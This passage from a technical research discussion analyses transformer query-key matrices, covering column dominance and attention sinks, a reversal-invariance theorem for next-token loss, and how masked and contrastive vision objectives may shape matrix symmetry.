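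Large columns of W may be connected to attention sinks. If column k is large, the k-th component of a key token's vector strongly affects its scores from many queries. In GPT-2, the first token's vector has a few enlarged components, so updates from pairs in which that token is the key would be concentrated in the matching columns. One could test this connection on the sink-free models that Gu and colleagues trained with sigmoid attention. If sinks contribute to column dominance, it should be weaker in those models.

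### Whether next-token loss has a direction

Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that next-token loss does not depend on the direction of text, which seems to conflict with the idea that causal training creates directional weights. The central theorem is that for any model and body of text, a relabelled model has exactly the same loss on the reversed text. The theorem assumes that the tokenizer splits reversed text in the same places and that the position embeddings can be flipped.

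The proof also reverses the causal mask, so the model still predicts each word from those that came before it in the original text. The theorem therefore covers only a renumbering of the positions. An ordinary model trained on reversed text keeps its usual mask and predicts earlier words from later ones. For that model, only a weaker result holds, which Sahasrabudhe also gives. The lowest achievable loss is the same in both directions because reversing a text does not change its entropy.

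Suppose a text contains only the phrases "San Francisco" and "San Diego", equally often. A model reading forwards can predict "San" with certainty, but has one bit of uncertainty about whether "Francisco" or "Diego" follows. Reading backwards, it has one bit of uncertainty about which of those two words it will see first, and can then predict "San" with certainty. The total uncertainty is the same in both directions, but the model has to learn different predictions.

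Equal losses therefore do not imply equal query-key matrices, and the argument does not refute Saponati and colleagues, but it does suggest a test of column dominance. Reversing a text swaps each token's two roles, so a token that was context for N − k predictions becomes context for k − 1. If large columns come from tokens serving as context more often, a model trained on reversed text should develop large rows instead. If it developed large columns again, the mask or the attention sink would be a more likely cause than word order. Sahasrabudhe reports no experiments, and no one appears to have published measurements of W in models trained on reversed text.

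### Contrastive and masked training in vision

Saponati and colleagues report that the difference between bidirectional and causal models extends to vision and audio. But vision encoders attend in both directions whether they are trained with a contrastive or a masked loss, so this difference does not distinguish the two losses. The only vision family with scores in the paper's lists is BEiT, a masked model. Its base versions score 0.39 to 0.40 on symmetry and its large versions 0.26 to 0.33. Showing an effect of the vision loss would require comparable scores for contrastive models.

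The derivation suggests looking in the last layer for a difference between visual training objectives. In a model that takes its summary from the CLS token, only that token's query in the last layer affects an image-level loss. The updates to that layer's query-key matrix therefore all have the form x_CLS xⱼᵀ, with no products in the opposite order. Under a masked loss, the queries of hidden patches across the image affect the loss, so at least the products of their position embeddings occur in both orders. The query-key matrices in the last layers of MoCo v3 and DINO might therefore be less symmetric than those of SimMIM and BEiT. The Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Project Proposal*, a call for student projects from Saponati's group, lists the effect of different visual training objectives on the query-key matrix as an open question.
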